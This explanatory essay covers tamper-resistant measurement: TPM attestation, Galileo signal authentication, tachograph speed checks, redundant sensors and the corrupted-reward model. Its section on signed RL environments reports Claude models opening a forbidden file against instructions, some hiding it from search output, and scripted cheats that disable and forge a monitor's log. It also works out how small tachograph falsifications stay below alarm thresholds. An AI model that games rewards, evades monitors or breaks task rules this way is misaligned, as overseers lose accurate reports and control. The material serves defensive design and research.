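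Mohamed, who works on Riot Games' anti-cheat system Vanguard, explained in late 2025 that software loaded early usually has more control over a computer and can alter what loads after it. The computer's built-in firmware runs first, and Windows and the game load much later. A cheat that starts before the anti-cheat software can therefore hide from it.

Two features protect this sequence. Secure Boot lets only trusted software load as Windows starts. The Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a security component that keeps a running fingerprint of what has loaded. It updates the fingerprint at each step:

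new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component).

A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different number. Each value recorded at startup depends on all the earlier ones, so a cheat program that loads third can't restore the final value the computer would have had without it. Activision's *Ready for Launch* (2025) describes Secure Boot and the TPM as parts of one system, in which Secure Boot starts the computer in a trusted state and the TPM confirms the integrity of key components.

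In remote attestation, the TPM signs its evidence with a key that ordinary software can't read, and a distant server checks it. Xbox's *Building a Trusted Gaming Future* (2025) says this evidence covers every important step of the hardware and Windows start-up. According to Blizzard's *Get Ready for Black Ops 7*, players' computers pass on the results when they connect, and the company's servers run the final check. A cheat would have to forge the signed evidence, which is much harder than changing a message on the player's screen.

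Some cheats bypass the processor and Windows by using plug-in cards that read and write the computer's memory directly. A hardware feature called the IOMMU is supposed to block cards that have no permission. Riot's researchers found that some motherboards reported this protection as active from the start when the firmware had failed to switch it on properly, giving a card a few seconds to insert code. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025) confirms the fault, and Mohamed links to security notices from four manufacturers. Signing the status report would not have helped, because the firmware itself issued the false report.

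The signing key can also fail. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes a flaw that could let an attacker with elevated privileges obtain credentials for a false key and use it to fake attestations. The University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* (2026) reports a way to bypass Windows 11's protections through some memory modules.

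Honest players fail these checks too. According to Call of Duty, some versions of AMD's TPM software return an error during attestation, and only a firmware update fixes it. Players who fail go into a separate matchmaking pool, where they can access only one playlist in each of the two current games. One failing computer restricts the whole party. Call of Duty describes this pool as small but gives no figures, so the checks' false positive rate is unknown. Mohamed likewise says a Vanguard restriction doesn't necessarily mean Riot suspects the player of cheating.

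Attestation also verifies only the computer. The adapters that imitate an official controller can be plugged into a machine that passes every test. To catch them, Activision looks for play beyond normal human ability, so it judges the readings instead of the device that sent them.

### Authenticated satellite positioning

A satellite receiver works out its position from radio signals that anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate. Galileo, the European satellite system, now adds a digital signature to the navigation data it broadcasts. It signs with a private key and publishes a second key that can only check signatures. The tachograph's sensor and recorder, by contrast, share a single session key, so either could forge the other's messages.

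Galileo's OSNMA service became operational on 24 July 2025. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) says that all newly registered lorries and buses in the European Union have needed a tachograph with this function since December 2025. The function lets a tachograph reject forged navigation data, such as false satellite positions.

*From Testing to Operations*, by EUSPA, the EU agency that runs the service, calls the result "authenticated, tamper-proof satellite navigation data". That may be fair for the data, but the calculated position also depends on when each signal arrives. The receiver multiplies each signal's travel time by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite, so a delay of one microsecond adds about 300 metres. Someone who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them with different delays could shift the calculated position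 without invalidating any signatures. The European GNSS Service Centre says that OSNMA reduces the effect of spoofing but doesn't prevent it, and that it offers no protection against jamming.

Galileo is now testing a second service that authenticates the signal used to measure distance. As the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) explains, the satellites encrypt one component of their signal. Users download the expected code sequences in advance, encrypted with keys that Galileo releases later. A receiver can record the signal, wait for the key and then check whether the recording contains the right code. Someone forging a signal would need the code before Galileo released the key. The receiver doesn't need to store any secrets, so a lorry's owner can't extract them.

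Even this would authenticate only the signal. If a driver moved the antenna to another vehicle, the receiver would report that vehicle's true position instead of the lorry's. A separate defence, comparing the satellite speed with the wheel speed, could expose this.

### A signed record for software agents

*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) applies the same ideas to AI agents that work on a computer. Such an agent is often rewarded by running tests on its finished work or reading its report, but the agent writes the report and may be able to edit the tests. Ghosh instead calculates the reward from a record that the agent can't write to.

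The agent works inside a container, a closed-off part of a computer with its own files and network. It can act only through a few routes, and Ghosh's system monitors all of them. A program called the harness runs the agent's commands. A gateway logs every attempt to reach the internet and forwards none of them. A filter blocks all other traffic except to the services the task needs. If some files are off limits, a monitor with higher privileges than the agent reports each time anything opens them. A separate signer, on a network the agent can't reach, signs every command and network request before it takes effect. It also signs every opening of a forbidden file as the operating system reports it.

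When the agent finishes, a verifier with no network connection checks the signatures and calculates the reward from the signed record, which includes the final state of the task's services. The verifier scores each requirement 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 only if the agent meets them all. A gap in the record or a failed signature makes the reward 0. Anyone with a copy of the record can repeat the calculation.

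The verifier checks what a command did, regardless of how the agent worded it. The operating system reports the same event whether the agent opens a forbidden file by naming it, splitting its name into two pieces, or searching the whole folder that contains it.

Before releasing a task, Ghosh tests the scoring program itself. The test runs prepared solutions and prepared cheats through the same harness as a real agent, and the task passes only if

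reward = 1 for every honest solution, and reward = 0 for every scripted cheat.

The release contains 4 honest solutions and 40 cheats across two tasks and a variant of one of them. The two honest solutions to each task use different methods, so that the scoring program doesn't accept only one method. Most of the cheats do the whole task honestly and add a single violation, so only that violation can explain their score of zero. One cheat tries to shut down the monitor, empty its log and forge its messages before opening a forbidden file.

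The scoring programs made mistakes at first. One cheat wrote a secret key backwards into a start-up script and earned full reward until Ghosh extended the scan. Some honest work scored 0. Each newly found flaw led to another scripted cheat or automatic software test, and to a new version number for the task.

In Ghosh's main experiment, agents had to replace a leaked access key without interrupting any service that used it. The instructions told them not to open a file containing other services' secrets. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 each attempted the task eight times. They opened the forbidden file in 11 of the 24 episodes. Haiku did so 7 times, Sonnet 3 times and Opus once.

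A check of the final state would have missed all 11 cases, because opening a file changes nothing. The agents typically opened the file while searching the whole folder for leftover copies of the old key, often as a last check on their own work, and weren't trying to steal anything. Some hid the file from the search results, apparently taking the instruction not to open it as an instruction not to display it.

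Ghosh then added a paragraph to the instructions. It restated the rule at the point where agents would make their last check, listed the files they could search and said that filtering the results did not make a search acceptable. The models then opened the forbidden file in 0 of 24 episodes. If the paragraph had no effect, a difference this large would occur about once in 10,000 experiments. However, the result comes from one task, and it can't separate the effect of repeating the rule from the effect of explaining it better. The improvements for Sonnet and Opus, taken alone, could be chance.

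This is good evidence that a signed record can reveal violations that ordinary scoring misses. There is much less evidence that the scoring would hold up if an agent trained against it. Ghosh found no rewarded shortcuts in 127 episodes with Opus 5.5 on eight tasks, but the model had not trained against these scoring programs. Ghosh warns that an agent trained against them might find loopholes that ordinary episodes don't reveal.

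### What a signature would prove in the warehouse

As long as the key is still secret, a valid signature on a reading proves that a device holding that key sent the reading and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the event in front of the device was real. In the earlier notation, a signature protects the readings *s* after they leave the sensor, so the scoring program can verify that it is calculating *f(s)* from genuine readings, but *f(s)* may still differ from the true reward *g(e)*.

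In Ghosh's environment, this gap is small for a rule such as "do not open this file", because the operating system opens the file and can report the event directly. But a camera above a warehouse shelf only captures an image of a parcel, and a carton with a copied label can produce the same image.

The designers could still block several attacks by building a signing chip into the casing of the camera and the scale, and pairing both with a reward computer on a network that the robot can't reach. Each reading would include a counter and a new random number, so the robot couldn't delete a reading unnoticed or replay yesterday's. The stock list and the weight tolerance would also need a signature from a key that only a supervisor holds, just as the workshop card protects calibration. These measures would stop a robot with network access from inventing log entries or loosening the scoring rule.

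A seal on a reward sensor would have to include a circuit that breaks with the seal and stops the reward immediately. Otherwise, the training process could reward thousands of false readings before someone noticed the broken seal. The prospect of a fine months later may deter a lorry driver, but not a robot, from breaking a seal.

Seals, device authentication and signed records do not protect against staged inputs. When the clumsy robot moves one parcel past the camera twice, leans on the scale or shelves a carton with a brick inside, the camera and scale sign accurate readings, and authentication makes the false result look more trustworthy.

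Ghosh's release test could reveal the problem before training begins. The designers would program the robot to shelve parcels honestly in two ways, and then to double-count a parcel, lean on the scale, shelve a brick, unplug the camera and replay old messages. If signed readings were the only protection, the last two should earn nothing, but the brick would probably still earn a point if its weight and label matched the stock list. The test can only include tricks that somebody has thought of, and running it on a real robot would take far longer than running Ghosh's scripts. The test would at least show the designers that detecting the brick requires another kind of measurement, such as an X-ray of the carton.

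## Redundant sensors and consistency checks

A signed reading can still be false, so designers often add a second instrument that measures the same thing in a different way. A magnet can hold a lorry's gearbox sensor at zero, but satellite positioning will still show the lorry moving. A consistency check compares the two readings and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Anyone tampering with the sensors then has to falsify both readings and make them match.

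### The smart tachograph's speed test

Tachograph makers were already adding second speed sources before satellites came into it. Commercial Motor's *VDO digitach upgrade will foil tampering* describes a 2012 model that took a second speed reading from the lorry's anti-lock brakes, ahead of a legal change due that October. The newer "smart" tachograph adds a satellite receiver. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) sets out how the recorder must compare satellite speed with gearbox speed:

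1. At least every 10 seconds, it calculates the difference between the two speeds, ignoring the sign.
2. It collects the differences from the last five minutes of movement, which makes 30 values.
3. It drops the largest 20%, or 6 values.
4. It averages the other 24.

If *d*₁ to *d*₃₀ are the differences in order from smallest to largest, the result is

*D* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₂₄) ÷ 24.

*D* is a trimmed mean, although the regulation calls it a median. It leaves out extreme values so that a brief glitch can't cause an alarm. When *D* stays above 10 km/h for five uninterrupted minutes of movement, the recorder stores a "vehicle motion conflict" with the time. An inspector has to work out later which reading was wrong, since the recorder doesn't stop the lorry or attribute the conflict to the driver. The test is off during ferry and train crossings, during calibration, and whenever no satellite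 position is available.

### Ten hours without a false alarm

Borio, Cano and Baldini (2018), in *Speed Consistency in the Smart Tachograph*, tested the rule on three ordinary cars for the Joint Research Centre. Two drove laps of the centre's campus in northern Italy, and the third made motorway trips of about 130 km. Each carried a satellite receiver and a device that read the car's own speed signal. The rule raised no false alarms in more than 10 hours of data.

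Single differences sometimes came close to 10 km/h, mostly when the motorway car was slowing down, but *D* stayed below 1 km/h on the campus and was only a little higher on the motorway. On its own, a 10-hour record without alarms is compatible with a false alarm every three or four hours, which would make the test useless for a driver who spends nine hours a day on the road. The wide margin between *D* and the alarm threshold is better evidence, and it suggests a much lower rate, at least in similar conditions. The experiments did not include a heavy lorry or dense city streets, where buildings block satellite signals.

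Tunnels did little harm. In a 670-metre tunnel, the receiver lost its signal for about 28 seconds. It repeated the last known speed for 10 seconds and then reported zero, but this produced too few bad samples to affect *D*.

Borio and colleagues then edited the recordings to imitate faults and fraud. When they delayed one speed series relative to the other, *D* passed 10 km/h at a delay of about 6 seconds on the campus and 10 seconds on the motorway, where speed changes less. The rule therefore tolerates small lags in untampered equipment, while satellite signals replayed from another journey would give speeds very different from those measured at the wheels. When they scaled one speed down, *D* reached the alarm level at a reduction of about 30% on the campus and 10% on the motorway. The average speeds were 33 and 110 km/h, so both reductions were roughly 10 km/h.

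These experiments tested only the arithmetic. Nobody attacked the equipment with a magnet or a transmitter, so the results don't show how well the whole system would withstand determined tampering.

### What the speed test misses

Suppose a lorry is travelling at a true speed *v*. Its gearbox sensor reads zero in *k* of the 30 samples and agrees perfectly with the satellites in the rest. The test drops six of the false samples, so for *k* above 6

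*D* = (*k* − 6) × *v* ÷ 24.

With six false samples or fewer, *D* is zero. At 110 km/h, seven false samples give 4.6 km/h, eight give 9.2 and nine give 13.8, so it takes nine to cross the alarm level. Borio and colleagues put the longest tolerable tunnel at about 70 seconds, but that is where the seventh false sample begins to distort *D*, and the alarm level comes later. More false samples are necessary at lower speeds:

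| True speed | False samples needed for *D* to exceed 10 km/h | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|
| 110 km/h | 9 | 90 seconds |
| 90 km/h | 9 | 90 seconds |
| 80 km/h | 10 | 100 seconds |
| 50 km/h | 11 | 110 seconds |
| 30 km/h | 15 | 150 seconds |

At 10 km/h or below, even 30 false samples wouldn't be enough.

Requiring *D* to stay high for five uninterrupted minutes makes the test even more lenient. At 90 or 110 km/h, a single burst of *k* false samples keeps at least nine of them inside the moving five-minute window for (*k* + 12) × 10 seconds. The burst must therefore contain at least 18 false samples, or three minutes of zeros, to reach the required 300 seconds.

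A lorry driver gains little from such short gaps, because the shortest break that counts under the working-time rules is 15 minutes, but a learning agent rewarded for every reading would gain from each gap. If it falsified 8 of every 30 samples indefinitely at 110 km/h, *D* would never rise above 9.2, even though more than a quarter of its readings would be false.

Small, steady errors also pass the speed test. If the gearbox speed is always *e* km/h too low, all 30 differences equal *e*, trimming changes nothing, and *D* equals *e*. The altered calibration constant that turns 90 km/h into 80 would put *D* at the limit but not over it, and the error would be smaller at lower speeds. Eurowag's *CORTE meeting*, a report on a gathering of tachograph enforcement specialists, mentions vehicles travelling at about 93 km/h while their tachographs record 90, a gap too small to fail the speed test.

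The test also fails if the cheat falsifies both speeds together. A driver could record satellite signals while parked and rebroadcast them to the receiver on the road, while a magnet holds the gearbox sensor at zero. Borio and colleagues conclude that a cheat now has to falsify both sources at once and make them agree, which is harder than using a magnet alone. Making them agree is easier for a driver who wants to fake rest, though, because both readings only have to stay at zero.

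Jamming the satellite signal is simpler than forging it, and it disables the test. Under the 2016 rules, the recorder stored a receiver fault only if the vehicle was moving and satellite data had been missing for more than three continuous hours.

Inspectors can't assume that a missing satellite signal means fraud. trans.info's *Attention hauliers* quotes a tachograph expert who says many drivers reported losing satellite positions on the same Friday. Suspected causes included solar activity, military exercises and Russian electronic warfare. trans.info's *Lack of GNSS signal* cites a May 2025 document in which the Council of the European Union attributes a growing number of disruptions mainly to Russia and Belarus.

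### What later rules added

Later rules added a comparison of distances, described in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/980* (2023). The recorder compares the distance between the current satellite position and the previous valid one with the distance the odometer has advanced in the meantime. This makes jamming riskier, because if a lorry covers 200 km in a straight line with its receiver jammed and its odometer frozen, the next valid position exposes the missing distance. The comparison would miss a lorry that drove out and back during the gap, because its two positions would coincide. It is also unlikely to catch a small, steady speed error. An error of 10 km/h adds up to only 28 metres in 10 seconds, which an allowance for ordinary positioning errors could hide.

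The second version of the smart tachograph also contains its own motion sensor. According to Logistics UK's *Smart Tachograph 2*, this sensor works independently of the satellites and the gearbox, and the recorder stores a motion conflict if the built-in sensor detects movement while the gearbox sensor does not. This counters the trick of making the gearbox and satellite speeds both read zero, since neither a magnet on the gearbox nor a false satellite signal should affect the built-in sensor.

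Manufacturers built some tachographs of this version, called "transitional" units, before Galileo's signature service became operational. These units can't check the signatures until they receive a software update. Until then, they record every valid position as authenticated, and their distance check uses the same unchecked positions. The rules may change again. Eurowag's *Tachograph Forum organized by European Commission, DG MOVE* (2026) lists new technical specifications for adoption in 2026, with possible improvements to enforcement.

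### Phones with tags and bicycles with two power meters

Motor insurers can check a driver's phone against a second device in the car. CMT's *The most advanced telematics platform* describes a stick-on tag that supplies "an extra layer of ground truth". In one of the company's patents, the tag stores its identifier and acceleration data and sends them to the phone. The phone adds its position from satellite navigation and sends everything to a server.

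If a driver puts the phone in a careful relative's car, it will be near the wrong tag or none, so the pairing should reveal the switch. If the driver peels off the tag and moves it with the phone, both devices will record the relative's driving and their readings will match. The tag's readings also reach the insurer through the phone, so someone who could use the phone to alter them in transit would control both sets of readings. CMT promotes the tag as a way to improve accuracy, and its value against fraud is an inference from the design.

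Virtual cycling has a similar check, known as dual recording. On platforms such as Zwift, riders pedal real bicycles on trainers at home. The trainer measures power, and the game calculates speed from that power and the rider's weight. A trainer that reads 10% too high makes its rider faster in the game, so organisers of serious races ask competitors to record the race on a second power meter, usually in the pedals or cranks. The organisers compare the two recordings. They have to allow for a difference of a few per cent, partly because the pedals measure power before the chain loses some of it to friction.

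Comparing the two power curves second by second can reveal a trainer that reads too high. But the rider owns both meters and handles both files, and could edit one recording to match the other. Dual recording also can't detect a false body weight, because neither meter measures it. If a rider who weighs 80 kg and produces 300 watts enters a weight of 72 kg, their apparent power per kilogram rises by 11%, and the two power curves still match.

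### Why independence matters more than number

Suppose the warehouse camera and scale each wrongly confirm 1% of the parcels that the robot failed to shelve. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same parcel 1% of 1% of the time, or once in 10,000 failures. A third independent sensor with the same error rate would reduce that to once in a million.

Now suppose that one error in ten has a cause that affects every sensor at once, such as a power dip or a parcel jammed across the whole shelf. Reliability engineers call this common-cause or shared-cause failure. If *p* is each sensor's error rate and β is the share of errors with a common cause, a standard approximation for *n* sensors is

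chance that all are wrong ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ.

| Number of sensors | All wrong, if errors are unrelated | All wrong, if a tenth have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 930 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

The third sensor cuts the risk a hundredfold if errors are unrelated, but it barely helps if one error in ten has a common cause, because the probability of a common-cause error, β*p*, doesn't shrink as the number of sensors *n* grows. The designers would do better to spend the money on removing the common cause.

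A consistency check can reject a correct sensor if most of the sensors make the same error. In November 2014, as a Lufthansa Airbus A321 climbed out of Bilbao, two of its three sensors for measuring the angle of the airflow froze in nearly the same position. The flight computers acted on the matching pair and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost height until the crew regained control.

A second satellite receiver on a lorry wouldn't help during regional jamming, which would block both receivers. Borio and colleagues suggest checking GPS positions against Galileo positions, which could expose a forger who imitates only one system. But the two systems share a frequency, so one jammer can block both. The speed reading from the anti-lock brakes may not be independent of the gearbox either, since the German lorry's concealed switch affected both its anti-lock brakes and its tachograph.

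The formula applies to accidental failures, but training can lead an agent to actions that falsify every sensor at once. If the agent gets a point only when the camera and scale agree, falsifying one of them earns nothing, while any movement that happens to falsify both earns a point and becomes more frequent. Sensors that almost never fail together in ordinary use can therefore fail together most of the time once an agent has trained against them. When choosing a second sensor, designers should ask whether a single action available to the agent could falsify both.

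### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

Suppose *n* accurate sensors all measure the same quantity, and a cheat controls up to *q* of them. If *n* is greater than *q*, at least one honest sensor remains, so any false reading causes a disagreement. The system can detect the tampering, but it may not be able to tell which reading is true. To recover the true value, it needs

*n* > 2*q*.

Suppose a cheat controls two of four sensors, and two sensors count 80 parcels while the other two count 100. The readings would be the same if the true number were 80 and the cheat had falsified the second pair, or if it were 100 and the cheat had falsified the first. No calculation can distinguish these cases, but a fifth sensor that the cheat doesn't control would break the tie. For the same reason, a tachograph with two speed sources can only record a conflict and leave an inspector to determine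 which source is wrong. Correcting one false speed automatically would take three independent sources.

Real systems rarely have several sensors for one quantity. In a lorry, for example, separate instruments measure position, speed and engine rotation rate. Control engineers handle such cases with secure state estimation, which combines the readings with a physical model of how the system moves. This method can recover the true state despite up to *q* false sensors if the readings would still determine that state after the removal of any 2*q* sensors. Otherwise, two different states could produce identical readings on all but 2*q* sensors. An attacker could then falsify half of those 2*q* sensors in one state and the other half in the other state, so that both states produced the same readings.

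The number of sensors can overstate how many false readings a system can tolerate. Suppose three cameras read the label on a carton and one X-ray machine scans the inside. Only the X-ray machine can distinguish the ordered goods from a brick, so if the robot falsifies the X-ray reading, the three cameras won't reveal a disagreement. To correct one false reading about the contents, the designers need three sensors that each measure the contents.

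These limits also assume that someone knows *q* in advance. An agent that learns to falsify one camera can probably falsify an identical one in the same way, so *q* may grow with the number of sensors.

### When the reward itself may be false

Consistency checks help designers find false readings. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines whether an agent can learn what its designers want when some of its rewards are false.

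In their model, the agent moves between states. A state is a complete situation, such as "the robot is at shelf A with a parcel in its gripper". Each state *s* has a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function, which can differ from state to state, turns this into the reward the agent observes:

observed reward in *s* = *C*ₛ(true reward in *s*).

In an uncorrupted state, *C*ₛ leaves the true reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, where *C*ₛ turns every reward into 1. The model covers sensor faults, software bugs and deliberate tampering because only the difference between the true and observed rewards matters.

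Everitt and colleagues measure failure as regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the truth from the start. In their impossibility theorem, they prove that if any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the worst regret any agent could suffer.

This follows from comparing any world with its mirror image, in which every true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption is changed so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it collects a true reward of *G* over *t* steps in the original, it collects *t* − *G* in the mirror image. Let *B* be the most that any behaviour could collect in the original, and *W* the least. The agent's regret is *B* − *G* in the original and *G* − *W* in the mirror image. These add up to *B* −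 *W*, the regret of the worst possible behaviour, so in at least one of the worlds the agent's regret is at least half of that.

A robot that receives a high reward in the shower cannot tell from anything it observes whether that reward is false. It would have the same problem with the reward for baking cakes if it did that instead.

The theorem allows any corruption, which is a worse case than most real situations. The paper therefore also assumes that at most *q* states are corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that many states have high true rewards. Even under these generous assumptions, an ordinary agent that maximises observed reward can do almost as badly as possible, because it settles in a corrupt state if that state has the highest observed reward.

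More surprisingly, an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about true ones can also do badly. It has no way to learn which states are corrupt, so it prefers whichever observed value seems the best sign of a high true reward, and that value may come from a corrupt state. In the worst cases, both agents lose an average of 1 − 1/*N* per step, where *N* is the number of states. With 25 states, that is 0.96 out of a possible 1.

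A simulation by Everitt and colleagues illustrates the first of these failures. They placed an agent on a grid of 25 tiles. Goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, found the corrupt tile and stayed there, averaging an observed reward of 0.924 and a true reward of 0.009 over 100 runs of a million steps.

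### How reports from other states restore learning

The agent on the grid could learn a tile's reward only by standing on that tile, so no other observation could contradict a corrupt reading. Everitt and colleagues call the alternative "decoupled feedback", in which an agent in one state can receive reports about the rewards of other states.

Their smallest example has two states, A and B, with rewards of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. A corrupt state can give false reports about both. Suppose the reports say that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1:

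| Type of feedback | Reports received in A | Reports received in B | Possible true rewards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state reports only its own reward | A = 0 | B = 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Each state reports both rewards | A = 0, B = 1 | A = 0, B = 1 | (0, 1) |

In the first row, either report could be false, and the agent can rule out only that both are. In the second row, the truth must be (0, 1), because any other truth would mean that both states gave false reports, which the agent knows is impossible.

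Under the general theorem, a state's reward is secure if the agent can observe it from at least one state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states. If this holds for every state and the agent can always get from one state to another, an agent that treats the reports as evidence will have zero average loss in the long run. The 2*q* limit is the same as for sensors because the proof relies on a majority vote.

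Everitt and colleagues use this result to compare ways of teaching an agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails the condition whenever any corruption is possible, since the agent gets information about each state only from that state. An agent that learns by watching a person does somewhat better, but it sees only what the person does in the current state, so it can still learn the wrong thing in a state where it systematically misperceives the person. Occasional careful evaluations by a supervisor can meet the condition if the agent receives them in a safe place such as the laboratory. When cross-checking is impossible, they suggest an agent that chooses at random among high-reward options.

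The positive result depends on the model's assumption that false reports come from particular states and that leaving those states restores accurate ones. But if a robot tapes a picture over a camera or edits a shared log, the reports stay false wherever it goes, and the number of corrupt states may far exceed *q*. The theorem also does not cover errors that every observer shares, such as a supervisor's mistaken idea of a well-packed shelf. So far its support is mathematical, and the paper's grid experiment did not test decoupled feedback.

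### The camera and the scale

The warehouse already checks for consistency by requiring a parcel's label and weight to both match the stock list. This defeats a robot that only leans on the scale or only holds a label up to the camera, but not one that counts parcels twice or shelves labelled cartons filled with bricks of the right weight.

The designers shouldn't copy the tachograph's calculation. A rule that dropped the 6 largest disagreements in every 30 parcels would let the robot falsify one reading for a fifth of its parcels with no risk of detection. Regulators need that tolerance because a false alarm can make an honest driver lose time and money. Withholding a doubtful point during training treats no one unfairly, so the designers can compare the readings for each parcel and set a tight limit. If the limit is too tight, though, the robot may learn to avoid parcels that are hard to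 read, such as shiny ones.

The system can also check the scale's earlier readings against a final weighing at the end of the shift. Suppose every parcel weighs 2 kg. If the robot shelves 80 parcels but the system counts 100, the counted weights add up to 200 kg, while the shelf holds only 160 kg. This comparison exposes double counting without new hardware. The robot could still pass the check by leaning on the scale again during the final weighing, or by leaving other objects of the right weight, such as bricks, on the shelf.

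In the corrupt reward model, the camera and the scale are a weaker safeguard than they appear. Both measure the shelf while the robot is there, so their readings belong to the same state. If the robot can falsify both readings in that state, the second instrument adds no independent check. Ten more instruments around the shelf would not help if the robot could falsify all their readings from there.

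A useful report on the shelf's contents would come from somewhere other than the shelf. For example, when a customer orders the goods, a packer at a dispatch desk opens the carton and sees whether it holds the goods or a brick. If the robot can't influence the desk, one report per parcel is enough. If no place is completely safe from the robot's influence but at most one can be corrupt, the designers need reports from three places.

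These reports arrive hours or days after the robot shelves the parcel, so the system has to hold back the point or correct it later, and the training process has to connect the late result with the right movement. The robot also mustn't choose which cartons reach the desk, because if it fetches the orders itself, it could learn to bring the packer only the good cartons and leave the bricks on the shelf.

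## Anomaly models trained on honest and faked behaviour

Having a packer open every carton would be slow, so designers also look for signs of tampering in the readings. An anomaly model flags patterns of readings that differ from those honest behaviour normally produces. It needs no extra instrument, and it can expose staged inputs, which seals and signatures can't. For example, a phone shaken to fake steps doesn't move quite like one in a walker's pocket.

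### Fixed plausibility rules

The simplest anomaly models are fixed limits on what is physically possible. The second version of the smart tachograph applies one to the gearbox sensor. According to Stoneridge's *Service Information Letter 24_012* (2024), the recorder stores a "motion data error" if the speed rises from 0 to more than 40 km/h within one second and then stays above 40 km/h for at least three seconds. No lorry can accelerate that fast, because it would take over 11 metres per second squared, more than the acceleration of an object in free fall. A driver who pulls a magnet off the sensor on the motorway could produce this pattern, because the reading jumps from zero to the true speed.

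The same driver can avoid the alarm by stopping before removing the magnet. Anyone who knows a fixed limit can plan around it.

Even a rule this simple can raise false alarms. Stoneridge, a tachograph maker, wrote the letter because two versions of its software were raising the alarm in lorries whose speed had not jumped from 0 to 40 km/h. It knew of no attempted tampering behind the alarms reported so far, and it asked the authorities not to punish drivers for them. An inspector could recognise a false alarm by checking that the detailed speed record showed no such jump.

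Strava also started with fixed rules, which a member of its product team describes in Bikerumor's *Strava is Now Using 'Enhanced E-Bike Detection'*. Strava cut each run into chunks, from 800 metres to marathon length, and excluded any chunk that beat the world record for its distance from the leaderboards. But there are no world records for hills, and a car in slow traffic doesn't break any. For cycling, Strava compared sprints on flat or rising roads with the speed of the professional sprinter Mark Cavendish. That limit didn't work on descents, where an amateur can go faster than Cavendish does on the flat. Strava also tried limits on climbing speed, but these still let vehicles through.

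A limit based on the best human performance accepts everything below it, so it can't catch a cheat who fakes the results of a good amateur.

### Strava's learned models

Strava's newer approach combines many weak clues. *EXACTLY How Strava Removed CARS from Leaderboard Performances* (2025), from the sports technology blog the5krunner, describes a model that calculates 57 features for every run and ride. They include simple ones, such as the average and variance of speed, as well as the rate of climb on hills and jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes. Another feature measures how quickly someone gets from a standstill to 20 mph and how often they can repeat it, because a cyclist, unlike a car, gets tired. Strava based this feature on tests of one fast cyclist on its staff.

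The model consists of decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Training adds the trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the errors that the earlier trees left. Every tree contributes a score. In the standard version of this method, the total score *z* gives the probability that a vehicle was involved:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)).

A total of 0 means a probability of 50%, 2 means 88% and 4 means 98%. A top speed of 80 mph would push the total strongly towards "car", but 25 mph would hardly change it, so the result would then depend on the other features. If the probability exceeds a threshold, Strava flags the activity before it reaches a leaderboard.

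Strava reports that its model flags 81% of activities that contain a vehicle. BikeRadar's *Strava deletes 2.3m electric bike activities to clean up ride-segment leaderboards* (2026) adds that users reported 72% fewer activities as "in a vehicle" after the tool's launch. This drop fits the 81% figure reasonably well, though a report records only a user's suspicion. The detection rate means little unless we also know how often the model flags honest rides, which neither figure measures.

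Strava then applied its models to old results, reprocessing the top 100 activities on every ride leaderboard, according to Cycling Weekly's *Strava removes 2.3 million rides from leaderboards in clampdown on cheats*. By early 2026 it had removed 2.3 million activities it attributed to e-bikes and 1.6 million it attributed to vehicles, which put 293,000 people back into top tens. If the vehicle model caught 81% of vehicle activities here too, it missed roughly 375,000.

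These 3.9 million removals include honest mistakes as well as cheating. Strava's guidelines, quoted in the5krunner's *Strava releases further details about HOW they protect leaderboard integrity* (2025), give examples of such mistakes, including choosing the wrong sport and leaving the GPS running on the drive home. A drive recorded by accident can produce the same readings as one recorded on purpose, so the model can estimate whether a car was involved but not whether the user meant to cheat. Strava therefore lets users correct flagged activities. the5krunner's *Strava Deliberately Removes 4 Million Activities from Leaderboards* (2026) explains that the activities stay on users' profiles, and that users can crop out the drive, change the sport or contest the decision.

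The vehicle model can also be relied on to detect only the kind of false reading it was trained on. A forged file from Bouffard's website imitates a person running at a believable pace, so there is no reason to expect a model that separates cars from bicycles to flag it.

### Who was driving, and which trips are missing

Motor insurers that use phones to measure driving have to work out who is driving. The 2020 survey *Vehicle Telematics Via Exteroceptive Sensors* distinguishes driver detection (whether the phone's owner is driving or is a passenger) from driver identification (which of several known people is driving).

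*TEXIVE* (2013) describes an early form of driver detection using only the phone's motion sensors. It relied on the assumption that drivers and passengers move differently, especially as they get into the car. Another method in the survey plays high-pitched beeps through the car's four loudspeakers, and the phone can estimate its position in the cabin from the beeps' arrival times.

Ebert, Xiong and Patel (2024) measured how well driver detection works in everyday use. For four weeks, participants used a research app with the same algorithms as leading motor insurers, and each week they reported the trips it had misclassified. The app classified 96.5% of all trips correctly, including 97.5% of those on which the participant drove and 91.2% of the others, although the last figure varied a lot.

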